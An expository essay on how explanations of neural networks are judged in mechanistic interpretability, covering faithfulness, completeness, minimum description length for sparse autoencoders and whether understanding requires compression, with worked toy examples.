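# Compression, completeness and the trade-off between accuracy and understandability in explanations of neural networks

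## What an explanation of a network is and what it can be judged on

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how the internal computations of trained neural networks produce the networks' behaviour. An explanation in this field is a description of how a network produces some behaviour, specific enough that a reader can use it to predict what the network will do. Researchers have published many explanations, of behaviours ranging from modular arithmetic in toy networks to choosing a name in an English sentence, and they need standards for telling good explanations from bad ones.

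*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites a case in which two research groups studied the same algorithmic task and reached seemingly valid explanations of the same model, but described contradictory mechanisms. Without agreed criteria, a reader can choose between them on little more than taste.

### The parts of a network and the tools for examining them

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations arranged in layers. Training fixes its *weights*, which then stay the same for every input. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes for each input, and each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before. A neuron that receives the activations 1.0 and 0.5 through weights of 2 and −1 computes 2 × 1.0 − 1 × 0.5 and passes on 1.5.

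A language model is a network that takes text, cut into word-pieces called tokens, and returns a probability for every possible next token. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) separates the model from the system around it, such as a chatbot that draws tokens from those probabilities and strings them together. Mechanistic explanations concern only the model. Most current language models are transformers, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes their layers as having two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, while multi-layer perceptrons, which are plain blocks of neurons, transform the information at each position. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers read.

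*Loss* measures how badly a model predicts, so lower is better. The usual version, cross-entropy, is the average surprise at the correct next token. If the model gives that token probability p, the surprise is −ln p, measured in nats (a logarithm to base 2 gives bits). For example, if a model gives the correct token probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01 in three predictions, the surprises are 0.11, 0.69 and 4.61 nats, and the loss is their average, 1.80 nats or 2.60 bits.

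Researchers test what depends on a component by *ablation*, which means replacing its activity with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on some other input. The component's effect is the intact model's score minus its score after ablation. A component is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it damages the behaviour, and a group of components is sufficient if the behaviour survives when researchers ablate everything else.

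A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) gives the standard example of the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a competent model completes with "Mary". To test a proposed circuit, researchers run the model on this sentence but replace the activations on every connection outside the circuit with those from a corrupted sentence. The circuit passes if the model still predicts "Mary". Such circuits often contain less than 5 per cent of a model's connections.

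Single neurons are hard to use in an explanation because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for *features*, directions in the space of activations that ideally stand for one concept each. For example, a layer of two neurons might have activations 1.2 and 1.6 on some token. Neither number means much alone, but if the direction (0.6, 0.8) stands for "inside a string of text", the activations equal 2 × (0.6, 0.8), which is that one feature active at strength 2. A *sparse autoencoder* is an auxiliary network that learns a large dictionary of such directions and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few of them. The number of features active on a token is called L0, which is 1 in this example.

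### Two useless extremes

Anyone with a network's weights can give an exact explanation of any of its outputs by running the network on the input and recording every multiplication and addition. This record proves that the input leads to the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it the straightforward explanation. It exists for every network, but they set it aside because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Interpretability researchers can read every activation exactly and repeat any experiment perfectly, which no biologist can do with a cell, but these measurements do not explain why a model generalises the way it does.

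The sentence "it predicts the next word" is at the other end. It is true, short and easy to understand, but it applies equally to good and bad language models and doesn't indicate which word either will predict. A prediction based on that sentence alone would give every token equal probability, which for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens means a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8 nats per token. The sentence resembles what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a telic explanation, one that gives a purpose but no mechanism. Their example is the statement that the heart exists to pump blood, which leaves out the chambers, valves and muscles.

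A useful explanation of a network gives more detail than a one-line summary and less than a full list of the weights. Every standard in the field is an attempt to define how much detail it should include.

### Four standards and one small network

An explanation of a neural network can be judged mainly on four properties: how long it is, how accurate and complete it is, how much it simplifies, and whether a person can follow it. An invented example shows that these properties are separate.

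Python programmers can wrap a string of text in single or double quotation marks, as long as the closing mark matches the opening one. Suppose a language model with one million weights has learned to close strings. Its mechanism is a much simplified version of a circuit that Gao, Rajaram and colleagues found in a real model (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). A "detector" neuron has activation 1 at an opening quotation mark. A "type" neuron has activation +1 at a double mark and −1 at a single one. An attention head multiplies the two activations at each position, adds up the products and writes the total at the end of the text, where a positive total produces a double mark and a negative total produces a single one.

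The invented network has a flaw. An apostrophe is the same character as a single quotation mark, and the detector responds to it weakly, at 0.4. A double-quoted string with one apostrophe gives 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the network closes it correctly. A double-quoted string with three apostrophes gives 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and the network closes it with the wrong mark. Suppose that a test set of 100 strings includes 4 double-quoted strings with three apostrophes, and that the network closes the other 96 correctly. Here are five explanations of what the network does.

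| Explanation | Length | Outputs matched, of 100 | Steps described | Can a person follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of all weights | 1,000,000 numbers | 100 | All | No |
| Table of the 100 strings with the network's answers | 100 rows | 100 | None | Yes, row by row |
| "It closes a string with the mark that opened it" | One sentence | 96 | None | Yes |
| The circuit, leaving out apostrophes | One paragraph | 96 | All, one of them simplified | Yes |
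| The circuit, with apostrophes at 0.4 | A slightly longer paragraph | 100 | All | Yes, with some arithmetic |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of an explanation's length: the number of entities it posits, the number of bits needed to write it down, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. The circuit has three entities, two neurons and a head. At 16 bits per weight, the full list of weights takes 16 million bits, while a paragraph of English takes a few thousand. The minimum description length principle uses bit counts like these to choose between hypotheses.

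The *accuracy* of an explanation is how closely its predictions of the network's outputs match the actual outputs. This is easy to confuse with how well the network does its task. The one-sentence rule gives the correct Python on all 100 strings, but the network gets 4 of them wrong, so the rule mispredicts the network on those 4. *Completeness* is the share of the network's behaviour, and of its internal parts, that an explanation accounts for. If closing marks make up one token in fifty, even the best circuit in the table leaves 98 per cent of the network's predictions unexplained. Researchers often express completeness as loss recovered, the fraction of a gap in loss that an explanation closes.

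Leaving out the apostrophes is an *idealization*, a deliberate falsehood that stays in an explanation because it helps understanding. Here it makes the explanation wrong about four outputs. Whether that is acceptable depends on the user. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that someone who wants to make crude interventions can use a coarser explanation than someone who has to guarantee a model's performance. For example, an engineer looking for where the network stores the type of quotation mark can ignore the apostrophes, unlike one who must promise that the generated code will always run.

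Understandability depends on the reader as well as the text. Barez and colleagues propose measuring it by how much better people predict the model's behaviour on new inputs when they have seen the explanation than when they haven't. A Python programmer with no explanation would probably guess the ordinary rule and be right on 96 of the 100 strings. The one-sentence explanation would then score 0 and the full circuit 0.04. A shorter explanation also isn't necessarily easier to understand, since compressing the list of weights into a zip file would shorten it without making it easier to follow.

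Barez and colleagues propose a framework that scores completeness and human interpretability separately. It also scores whether a method attributes the behaviour to the right components, whether its findings hold when the random seed or wording changes, and whether the components it names are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour. Barez and colleagues also observe that researchers often demonstrate how understandable their explanations are but pay less attention to whether the explanations match the mechanism, which rewards explanations for being persuasive.

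### Matching outputs and matching steps

Two of the explanations in the table match 96 outputs, but only one of them describes any steps. The usual test of a circuit also compares outputs, so it checks steps only indirectly. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. They measured how strongly the model preferred the right name to the wrong one, and the full model scored 3.56. When they knocked out everything outside their circuit, the score changed by 0.46, or 13 per cent. They called this agreement *faithfulness* and warned that it was not enough. When they knocked out the main heads that supply the name, backup heads took over, so a circuit could score well while omitting parts the model can use.

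They therefore added two checks, which *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes. To check completeness, they knock out randomly chosen circuit components and test whether the circuit and the full model still behave alike. To check minimality, they remove components from the circuit and look for a marked change in behaviour, which would show that the circuit has no unnecessary components.

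A circuit can pass one check and do badly on another. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies how language models pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Seventy-nine attention heads running alone kept about 60 per cent of the margin used to measure performance. A set of 189 heads did better than the intact model, so strictly speaking it did not match the model. The paper counts this larger set as complete within the layers where the mechanism sits, but concedes that it is not as sparse as minimality requires.

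All these tests intervene inside the network but measure the effect on its output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish *behavioural faithfulness*, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from the stricter *explanatory faithfulness*. The latter requires the activations that the explanation implies at each layer to closely match the model's own, over a stated range of inputs. It can more plainly be called mechanism faithfulness.

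In the toy network, the stronger requirement can distinguish between explanations that predict the same outputs. Suppose every test string follows an equals sign, as in `name = "abc`. A rival explanation could then be that one neuron detects the equals sign and a head copies whichever mark comes next. It predicts the same outputs as the circuit without apostrophes, so each matches 96. But over the four tokens `name`, `=`, `"` and `abc`, the rival implies detector activations of 0, 1, 0, 0, while the actual activations are 0, 0, 1, 0. Ablating the detector at the quotation mark, by setting it to zero, lowers the head's total from +1 to 0, while the rival implies no change. The rival also fails on `print("abc`, which has no equals sign. Under the rival explanation the head has nothing to copy, but the network still closes the string.

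Explanations vary in how well they meet this requirement. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that a 2023 explanation by Nanda and colleagues of how a small network does modular arithmetic could count as explanatorily faithful. They note that other explanations match the network less closely layer by layer, and appreciably change its performance when researchers substitute them for part of its computation. The definition also presupposes that a network contains one internal account for an explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this assumption with an argument borrowed from the philosophy of science. If an explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations also behave as representations should under intervention, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the explanation to be far from the real mechanism. This argument depends on how strict the tests are, and they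 allow that the significance levels in current use may be much too lax to support it.

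## Description length as a measure of an explanation

The table of five explanations has columns for length and outputs matched, but it doesn't show how much extra length a correct prediction is worth. The minimum description length principle (MDL) determines this by measuring both length and accuracy in bits.

### Two-part codes

Suppose a sender has to transmit some data D to a receiver. The sender can state a hypothesis M about the data and then send whatever the receiver still needs in order to recover the data exactly. The total cost is

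L(M) + L(D|M)

where L(M) is the number of bits it takes to state the hypothesis, and L(D|M) is the number it takes to send the data to someone who already has the hypothesis. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, trace the principle to Rissanen, who proposed in 1978 that one should choose the hypothesis with the lowest total.

L(D|M) is the model's loss expressed as a code length. With a suitable code, sending an outcome takes as many bits as its surprise, so an outcome with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits. Complexity and error are then in the same unit, as *Bayesian symbolic regression* (2025) points out for equations fitted to data, so nobody has to choose how to weight one against the other.

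In the quotation-mark example, the data are the network's answers on 100 strings, and the one-sentence rule is wrong about 4 of them. There are 3,921,225 ways to pick 4 strings out of 100, so a receiver who knows there are four exceptions needs log2 3,921,225 bits, or about 22, to identify them. Explaining the apostrophes takes at least another clause of English, which is a few hundred bits at 8 bits per character, so the shorter explanation has the lower total. But on 100,000 strings with the same 4 per cent of exceptions, the corrections take about 24,000 bits, far more than the clause about apostrophes, so including the clause gives the lower total. The right amount of detail under MDL therefore grows with the amount of behaviour to be explained.

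Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, report both terms for real, very small networks. In one task, the networks predicted strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A network selected by MDL took 139 bits to describe and left 1,529 bits of surprise in the training data, for a total of 1,668. A network selected with a standard penalty on weight size took 460 bits to describe and left 1,498 bits of surprise, for a total of 1,958. The second network's description was 321 bits longer but reduced the surprise by only 31 bits, and on the test set the network gave some correct continuations a probability of zero.

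Abudy and colleagues also explain why counting a network's weights cannot replace counting its bits. A single very precise weight could in principle encode an entire body of text in its digits, yet it would add only 1 to a count of nonzero weights. They write each weight as a fraction, so 1/10 takes fewer bits than 1117/50,000, even though 1/10 is the larger number. A different code would give different lengths, because a description length always depends on a language that the sender and receiver have agreed on beforehand. Much of the disagreement about MDL in interpretability is about which language to use.

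Another method, prequential coding, avoids stating the hypothesis. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender transmits one answer at a time, encoded with the network's current predictions, and both sides then train on that answer. If the correct answers have probabilities of 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/2 when their turns come, the total is 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7 bits. If the finished network needs 1 bit per answer, the data account for 4 of the 7 bits, and the other 3 are the excess from encoding answers before the network had finished learning. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that this excess can serve as an upper bound on a form of the trained network's description length. This is useful for measuring networks, but it doesn't give a person a hypothesis to read, so an explanation needs the two-part form.

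### A sparse autoencoder as a message

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied two-part codes to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They imagine a sender transmitting a language model's activations to a friend, with some tolerance for error. For each token, the sender transmits the active features and their strengths. The sender also transmits the decoder, the half of the SAE that contains the dictionary. The friend uses the decoder to turn the features back into approximate activations. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare the features to a program's source code and the decoder to the compiler.

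In the notation above, L(M) is the description length of the decoder, and the description length of the features makes up most of L(D|M). The rest of L(D|M) would be the bits needed to correct the remaining error. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave these out and instead look for the shortest code among the SAEs whose error stays below a fixed maximum. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper that Ayonrinde co-authored, defends this choice. It argues that a scientist with noisy data has to balance complexity against fit, but an interpretability researcher can measure the error exactly and so can treat the two separately.

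The cost of the features for one token follows from three quantities. The dictionary has D features, of which L0 are active. To name one feature out of D, the sender needs log2 D bits. To give its strength, the sender needs B bits, where B depends on how finely the strengths are rounded. Features that the sender doesn't name are zero and cost nothing. Each active feature therefore costs B + log2 D bits, and the description length (DL) of the whole set is

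DL ≲ L0 (B + log2 D)

*Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) uses the same count for messages that AI agents exchange. Its dictionary has 4,096 entries, so each index takes 12 bits.

In this formula, description length depends on dictionary size as well as sparsity. Halving L0 halves the description length if nothing else changes, but an SAE with fewer active features usually needs a larger dictionary to reach the same error, and then each index takes more bits.

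Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate this with an SAE that Joseph Bloom trained on layer 8 of GPT-2. It has 25,000 features, of which 65 are active on a typical token, and they allow 7 bits for each active feature's strength. They compare it with two extremes. In the dense one, the sender transmits the layer's 768 activations directly. In the sparse one, the dictionary has an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, so exactly one feature is active for each sequence.

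| What the sender transmits for each token | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 65 active features out of 25,000 | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
| The 768 raw activations | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| One entry out of 50,257^128 | 1 × (7 + 1,999) | 2,006 |

*Interpretability as Compression* gives 13,993 bits for the one-entry code, but the correct figure is 2,006. The formula adds the 7 bits of a strength to 1,999, but one of the authors told a reader in the comments under the forum version that they had multiplied the two numbers. The author also noted, correctly, that 1,999 is still more than 1,405. The SAE's code therefore remains the shortest of the three, but the other two change places. With the published number, the one-entry code is by far the longest, while with the corrected number it is less than half as long as the raw activations and only 43 per cent longer than the SAE's code.

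### What the comparison leaves out

The margin of 43 per cent depends on leaving out the decoder. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave it out because the sender transmits it only once, so the bits it adds per token shrink towards zero as the number of tokens grows. This is reasonable for the GPT-2 SAE. Its dictionary has 25,000 × 768 = 19.2 million numbers, which take up about 154 million bits at 8 bits each. The SAE saves 3,971 bits per token compared with raw activations, so the savings match the size of the dictionary after roughly 39,000 tokens, a tiny amount of text by the standards of language models.

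Leaving out the decoder's length isn't reasonable for the one-entry code. Suppose the dictionary lists only the activations that occur in a dataset of one billion tokens, instead of all that could occur. An index into this list takes log2 10^9 bits, or about 30, far fewer than the SAE's 1,405. By the formula alone, a table that stores the whole dataset is then a much better explanation than the SAE. But the table's decoder has to store 768 numbers for every token, which takes at least as many bits as sending the raw activations. Because this dictionary grows with the data, the decoder's length per token doesn't fall as more tokens are added.

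Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is also slightly unfair because the SAE reproduces 93 per cent of the variance in the activations, while they treat the other two codes as exact. The unfairness may be more than slight. By a classical result of information theory, a sender who encodes numbers in long blocks can transmit them with a squared error of 7 per cent of their variance using at most ½ log2(1/0.07), or about 1.9, bits each. That makes about 1,470 bits for 768 activations, nearly the same as the SAE's 1,405.

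The SAE estimate is also too high. The formula includes about 300 bits for the order of the 65 features, which the receiver doesn't need. A sender could save more bits by giving common features shorter index numbers. The GPT-2 figures illustrate the calculation, but they are too rough to establish that SAE features are an especially compact way to write activations.

### Pen strokes from handwritten digits

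A fairer comparison holds the error fixed. Ayonrinde and colleagues did this with SAEs trained directly on images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, rather than on a network's activations. They varied the dictionary size and the number of active features, and kept the SAEs that reached a mean squared error of 0.0150 on test images. They then rounded the feature strengths as coarsely as they could without noticeably changing the error, which left about 5 bits for each nonzero value. Finally, they used how often each feature took each value to calculate the average number of bits needed to encode it, and looked for the SAE with the smallest total across its features.

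The SAEs with small dictionaries and many active features had long codes because the code had to include the strengths of so many features. Their features looked like dots or small fragments of digits. The SAEs with very large dictionaries and few active features also had long codes, because specifying which features were active took many bits. Their features looked like whole digits copied from the dataset. The SAE with the shortest code was between these extremes, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

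The result is encouraging because a person would describe a written digit by its strokes. But it comes from a single small experiment in which the researchers judged the features by looking at them. According to the forum version, they also had to stop training the largest SAEs early to prevent overfitting, which made those features noisier and perhaps less appealing.

Which of two SAEs has the shorter code may also depend on the error tolerance. A forum commenter raised this possibility, and an author expected it to be true, at least when every feature gets the same precision, but had not tested it rigorously. If so, the shortest explanation of a set of activations depends on how much error is allowed.

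### When a combined feature is worth having

SAEs with larger dictionaries often replace one feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call *feature splitting*. Splitting can be useful, as when a feature for mathematical terms is replaced by separate ones for quantifiers and category theory. It can also be wasteful, as in a model cited by Ayonrinde and colleagues in which dozens of features all represented the letter P in different contexts. Useful and wasteful splitting can't be distinguished by counting active features, but Ayonrinde and colleagues give a small example in which they can be distinguished by description length.

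Let A and B be two concepts that are each either present or absent. A plain dictionary has one feature for A and one for B, and both are active when both concepts are present. A split dictionary has three features, "A without B", "B without A" and "A and B together", of which at most one is active. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well. An on-off feature that is active with probability p costs on average

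H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2 (1 − p)

bits per input. Suppose that A and B each occur on 10 per cent of inputs, independently, so that they coincide on 1 per cent. The plain dictionary costs 2 × H(0.1) = 2 × 0.469 = 0.938 bits. In the split dictionary, the features for A alone and B alone are each active on 9 per cent of inputs and the combined feature on 1 per cent, so the cost is 2 × H(0.09) + H(0.01) = 2 × 0.436 + 0.081 = 0.954 bits.

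Now suppose that A and B each still occur on 10 per cent of inputs but occur together on 9 per cent. The plain dictionary still takes 0.938 bits, while the split dictionary takes 2 × H(0.01) + H(0.09) = 0.598 bits.

| A and B coincide on | Plain: average L0 | Plain: bits | Split: average L0 | Split: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| 9% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.11 | 0.598 |

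Splitting lowers L0 in both rows, so minimising L0 always favours it. Description length favours splitting only when the concepts coincide often enough, which with these probabilities means on more than about 2.5 per cent of inputs, two and a half times the rate expected by chance. This seems a sensible rule, since two concepts that nearly always occur together may merit a joint feature, but "red" and "square" don't need one just because some squares are red.

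Minimising L0 and minimising description length can also lead to different features when concepts form a hierarchy. Suppose that 20 per cent of inputs concern animals and half of those concern birds. An SAE can learn one feature for birds and one for all other animals, which gives an average L0 of 0.20 and takes 2 × H(0.1) = 0.938 bits. Or it can learn a feature for "animal" and a second feature for "bird" that can be active only when the first is. The average L0 rises to 0.30, but the description length falls to H(0.2) + 0.2 × H(0.5) = 0.922 bits, since the sender transmits nothing about birds on the 80 per cent of inputs without animals. The reduction is small here, but the second arrangement matches how people classify animals, and an SAE that minimises L0 would not learn it.

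### Why Ayonrinde and colleagues require more than shortness

The calculation for A and B depends on an unstated assumption that the sender encodes each feature separately. The two dictionaries differ in description length only because of this. Both convey the same information, namely which of the two concepts are present, so a sender that exploited every dependence between features could transmit either one in the same number of bits. That number is 0.938 when A and B are independent and 0.595 when they coincide on 9 per cent of inputs.

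Ayonrinde and colleagues impose this restriction deliberately, through a property they call *independent additivity*. If z is a set of active features z1, z2 and so on, and e(z) is its explanation, the property requires that

e(z) ≈ e(z1) + e(z2) + …

A reader can then understand each feature alone and add up the results. For activations this means adding vectors, and for English it can mean stringing adjectives together, as in "the big blue bouncy ball". The total description length is likewise the sum of the description lengths of the individual features.

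The argument for requiring that each feature be understandable on its own rests on the limits of human memory. A dictionary of 25,000 features contains about 312 million pairs. If the meaning of one feature depended on which others were active, nobody could learn the dictionary, however short its messages were. An SAE with an ordinary linear decoder meets this requirement because each feature adds its own direction to the total regardless of the others. A hierarchy such as animal and bird also meets it, as long as the reader treats each tree of features as one unit. A decoder that combines features in arbitrary nonlinear ways doesn't, so such decoders are excluded even though they could compress activations further.

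*Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026), which looks for efficient ways to send a transformer's activations between computers, suggests how much shorter than the SAE's code a description can be. With a learned compression scheme, GPT-2 predicted text as well as it did with uncompressed activations, using 150 bits per token instead of 12,288. That is about a ninth of the length of the SAE's code, though the comparison is rough because the activations themselves may have adapted to being compressed. If length were the only criterion, the compression scheme would be a much better explanation than the SAE, but nobody would read those 150 bits as an explanation.

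Independent additivity excludes such codes, but it is a property of the decoder and doesn't guarantee that any single feature means something to a person. The 1,405 bits specify, for instance, that feature 17,302 is active at a certain strength, but somebody still has to work out what that feature stands for. Gauderis and colleagues count this work separately. In their account, the total length of an explanation is its *representation complexity*, the bits needed to describe the parts and how they connect, plus its *interpretation complexity*, the bits needed to relate those parts to concepts the reader has. Rewriting a network in simpler parts improves the explanation only if it reduces representation complexity by more than it increases interpretation complexity. A rewrite that saves 300 bits in describing connections but introduces parts that take 400 more bits to interpret makes the explanation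 100 bits longer.

Interpretation complexity varies from reader to reader, and Gauderis and colleagues offer no direct way to measure it. They propose instead choosing a code that gives short descriptions to structures people are expected to find readable, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. If the expectation is correct, compressing the network also makes it easier to understand. But the expectation then determines much of what MDL was supposed to determine, and only experiments with readers could confirm it.

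### Later work on parameters and language models

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) applied description length to a network's weights instead of its activations. They split all of the weights into components that must add up to the original weights. This is stricter than matching outputs, since two networks with different weights can behave identically. As few components as possible should be needed on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. Their method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks with a small error.

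*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses MDL to group components of a language model's weights into clusters. The objective balances two lengths. The first is the average size of the weight matrices that a researcher has to inspect to understand a single output. The second is the length of the description needed to specify which cluster is used on each input across the whole dataset. When the second length is short, the same clusters recur, so explanations of single outputs can be merged into general ones. The paper explicitly assumes that longer descriptions are harder to understand.

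Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, question whether short and accurate codes have readable features. They count active features instead of bits, and compare SAEs whose features each stand for one concept with SAEs whose features may mix several. Suppose two concepts occur together on 10 per cent of inputs and never apart. With one feature per concept, an SAE either uses 0.2 active features on average or leaves some error. With a single mixed feature, it uses 0.1 and leaves no error. Under their simplifying assumptions, a small dictionary can favour mixing even when the concepts are statistically independent, if they coincide often enough. Ayonrinde and colleagues reached the opposite result for independent concepts, but they did not limit the size of the dictionary or allow any extra error.

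Mencattini and colleagues then examined published SAEs for Gemma, a family of language models from Google. Real concepts can't be observed directly, so researchers rely on indirect scores of how readable the features are. If the theory is right, an SAE that has both fewer active features and a smaller error than another should tend to mix concepts more. But AutoInterp, a score in which a language model judges how well the features can be explained, favoured the SAE that should mix concepts more in 89 per cent of such pairs in one set of SAEs, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The best of the nine scores did so in 35 per cent.

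They conclude that none of the scores clearly tracks the mixing of concepts. The results could instead reflect flaws in the trained SAEs, because the theorem describes the best possible SAE for each combination of length and error, and a real SAE can fall well short of that. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations, so it remains unclear whether a shorter code for a language model's activations is also more readable.

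## Whether an explanation must be shorter than the network

Minimum description length ranks explanations by their length, but it doesn't set a maximum. A philosophical argument does, because it makes compression part of what understanding is:

- To understand something is to compress it.
- A description as long as its object compresses nothing.
- Therefore, an explanation that lets someone understand a network must be shorter than the network.

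The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld defended the opening claim in *Understanding as Compression* (2019), arguing that a person understands a phenomenon to the extent that they can generate useful information about it from a short representation. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin put it more bluntly as "comprehension is compression".

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, illustrate the appeal of this idea with astronomy. Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets for two decades. Johannes Kepler found three laws with which an astronomer can calculate those positions from a few numbers for each planet. Kepler's laws are much shorter than Brahe's records, and people who learn them understand the planets better.

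### Shorter descriptions that explain nothing

Like zipping the list of weights, quantizing or pruning a network shortens it without explaining it. *Quantizing* the network that closes quotation marks means rounding its million weights so that each needs fewer bits. At 4 bits each, they take 4 million bits instead of 16 million. *Pruning* it means setting the least important weights to zero. If 100,000 weights remain, their values take 1.6 million bits and a list of their positions takes about 470,000 more, or about 2.1 million in total. Even if the network's answers stay the same, the reader still has to make sense of a million rounded numbers or 100,000 precise ones.

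A training script can be shorter still. If a program generated all the strings in the training data, then that program, the training code and the random seed determine every weight. Together they might take 5,000 characters, or 40,000 bits, which is 1/400 of the length of the list of weights. Anyone with the same hardware could use them to reproduce the network exactly, but they contain nothing about a detector neuron or an attention head.

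Queloz and Beckmann discuss a similar case, in which a stenographer rewrites Brahe's records in shorthand. The shorthand uses regularities in Brahe's notation, while Kepler's laws use regularities in how planets move. Both shorten the records, but only the laws help anyone predict where Venus will be next month. Queloz and Beckmann think that understanding a domain means having a mental model that preserves the relations between its parts. Such a model makes the domain more predictable, and people don't need to store separately what they can predict. Compression is therefore a consequence of understanding, not the same thing.

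These cases refute the claim that understanding is nothing more than compression, but not the argument's conclusion, which requires only that understanding always involves some compression. Queloz and Beckmann accept this weaker claim, even for a chess grandmaster who can't put their knowledge into words.

### What the explanation has to compress

Queloz and Beckmann say that a model M compresses data D if the two-part code, L(M) + L(D|M), is shorter than the raw data, so whether an explanation compresses anything depends on what counts as the data. If researchers want to understand the network's behaviour, the data are its answers. Each answer is a single or a double mark, which takes one bit, so the answers to a billion strings take a billion bits. An explanation of 20 million bits that predicted them all would be longer than the network but 50 times shorter than the list of answers. The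 argument's conclusion follows only if someone wants to understand the weights themselves.

The list of weights also compresses the behaviour, since 16 million bits are enough to generate all billion answers. Queloz and Beckmann use the term *opaque understanding* for models that predict accurately but are too complex to communicate, and they include many deep learning systems and large climate models. The term refers to a system's understanding of the world, but an explanation of a network could also be opaque if it predicted every activation correctly but was too complicated for anyone to learn.

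They prefer simple models mostly because people have to remember a model, reason with it, show others that they understand it, and teach it. These are good reasons to limit the length of an explanation, but that limit depends on the reader and has little to do with the length of the network. A network with 67 million weights takes about a billion bits to store. An English explanation half that length would be about 11 million words, which is too long to be useful to most readers.

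Requiring an explanation to be shorter than the network is too strict for very small networks. A neuron with weights of 2 and −1 takes 32 bits at 16 bits per weight. The sentence "it subtracts the second input from twice the first" takes 400 bits at 8 bits per character, but it is still a good explanation.

### How much depends on the language

The sentence about the neuron is longer than the weights because English spends more bits on the same content. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, liken a model's interpretability to its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. This length also depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. According to the *invariance theorem*, a classical result from the 1960s, any two general-purpose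 languages U and V have a constant c such that for every object x

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

where K_U(x) is the length of the shortest program in U that outputs x. To prove it, write an interpreter for V in the language U and put it in front of the shortest program in V. The interpreter's length is c, which doesn't depend on x.

The constant hardly matters for very long objects, but it can be much larger than an explanation. Suppose it is 100,000 bits in both directions. This is less than 1 per cent of the 16 million bits in the list of weights, so a paragraph will be shorter than that list in either language. But if two explanations take 3,000 and 5,000 bits in one language, the theorem doesn't determine which is shorter in the other, because the constant is 50 times the difference between them. The constant can also be arbitrarily large. For example, a language could have a one-bit command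 that prints the whole network, as long as its interpreter contained the 16 million bits.

A smaller vocabulary can also make a language harder to use. Queloz and Beckmann take an example from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. Logicians can define "and", "or", "not" and "if" using a single symbol, the Sheffer stroke, where A ↑ B means "not both A and B", but nearly every statement is longer when written with only the stroke. The statement that A is true exactly when B is true takes three symbols in ordinary notation and 23 with the stroke, not counting brackets.

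Gauderis and colleagues concede that the complexity of an explanation depends on the interpreter's goals, prior beliefs and computing ability. They minimise this complexity within an error limit set by the user. The limit applies to every component as well as to the final output, so the explanation must be detailed enough to reconstruct what each component does.

Under the *parsimony criterion*, a rewrite must save at least as many bits of representation as it adds in interpretation. The criterion assumes that the rewritten network behaves the same way as the original and that the interpreter uses the same method to relate parts to concepts in both. Compression alone guarantees an improvement only if shortening the code never makes it harder to interpret.

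Even then, the guarantee applies to the sum of the two complexities, which is only an upper limit on the explanation's minimal length. If the limit falls from 2,000 bits to 1,700, an explanation that needed only 1,000 bits might not get any shorter.

Gauderis and colleagues analyse a small classifier that identifies an animal and its colour from 64 input features. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each box or wire in a diagram of the network. The last column below shows the result of counting 80 bits for each box or wire instead.

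| How the diagram divides the classifier | Boxes and wires | Weights | Bits at 16 per box or wire | Bits at 80 per box or wire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large matrix | 3 | 256 | 2,096 | 2,288 |
| Animal and colour parts, with a shared step | 10 | 208 | 1,824 | 2,464 |
| Animal and colour parts, fully separate | 9 | 200 | 1,744 | 2,320 |

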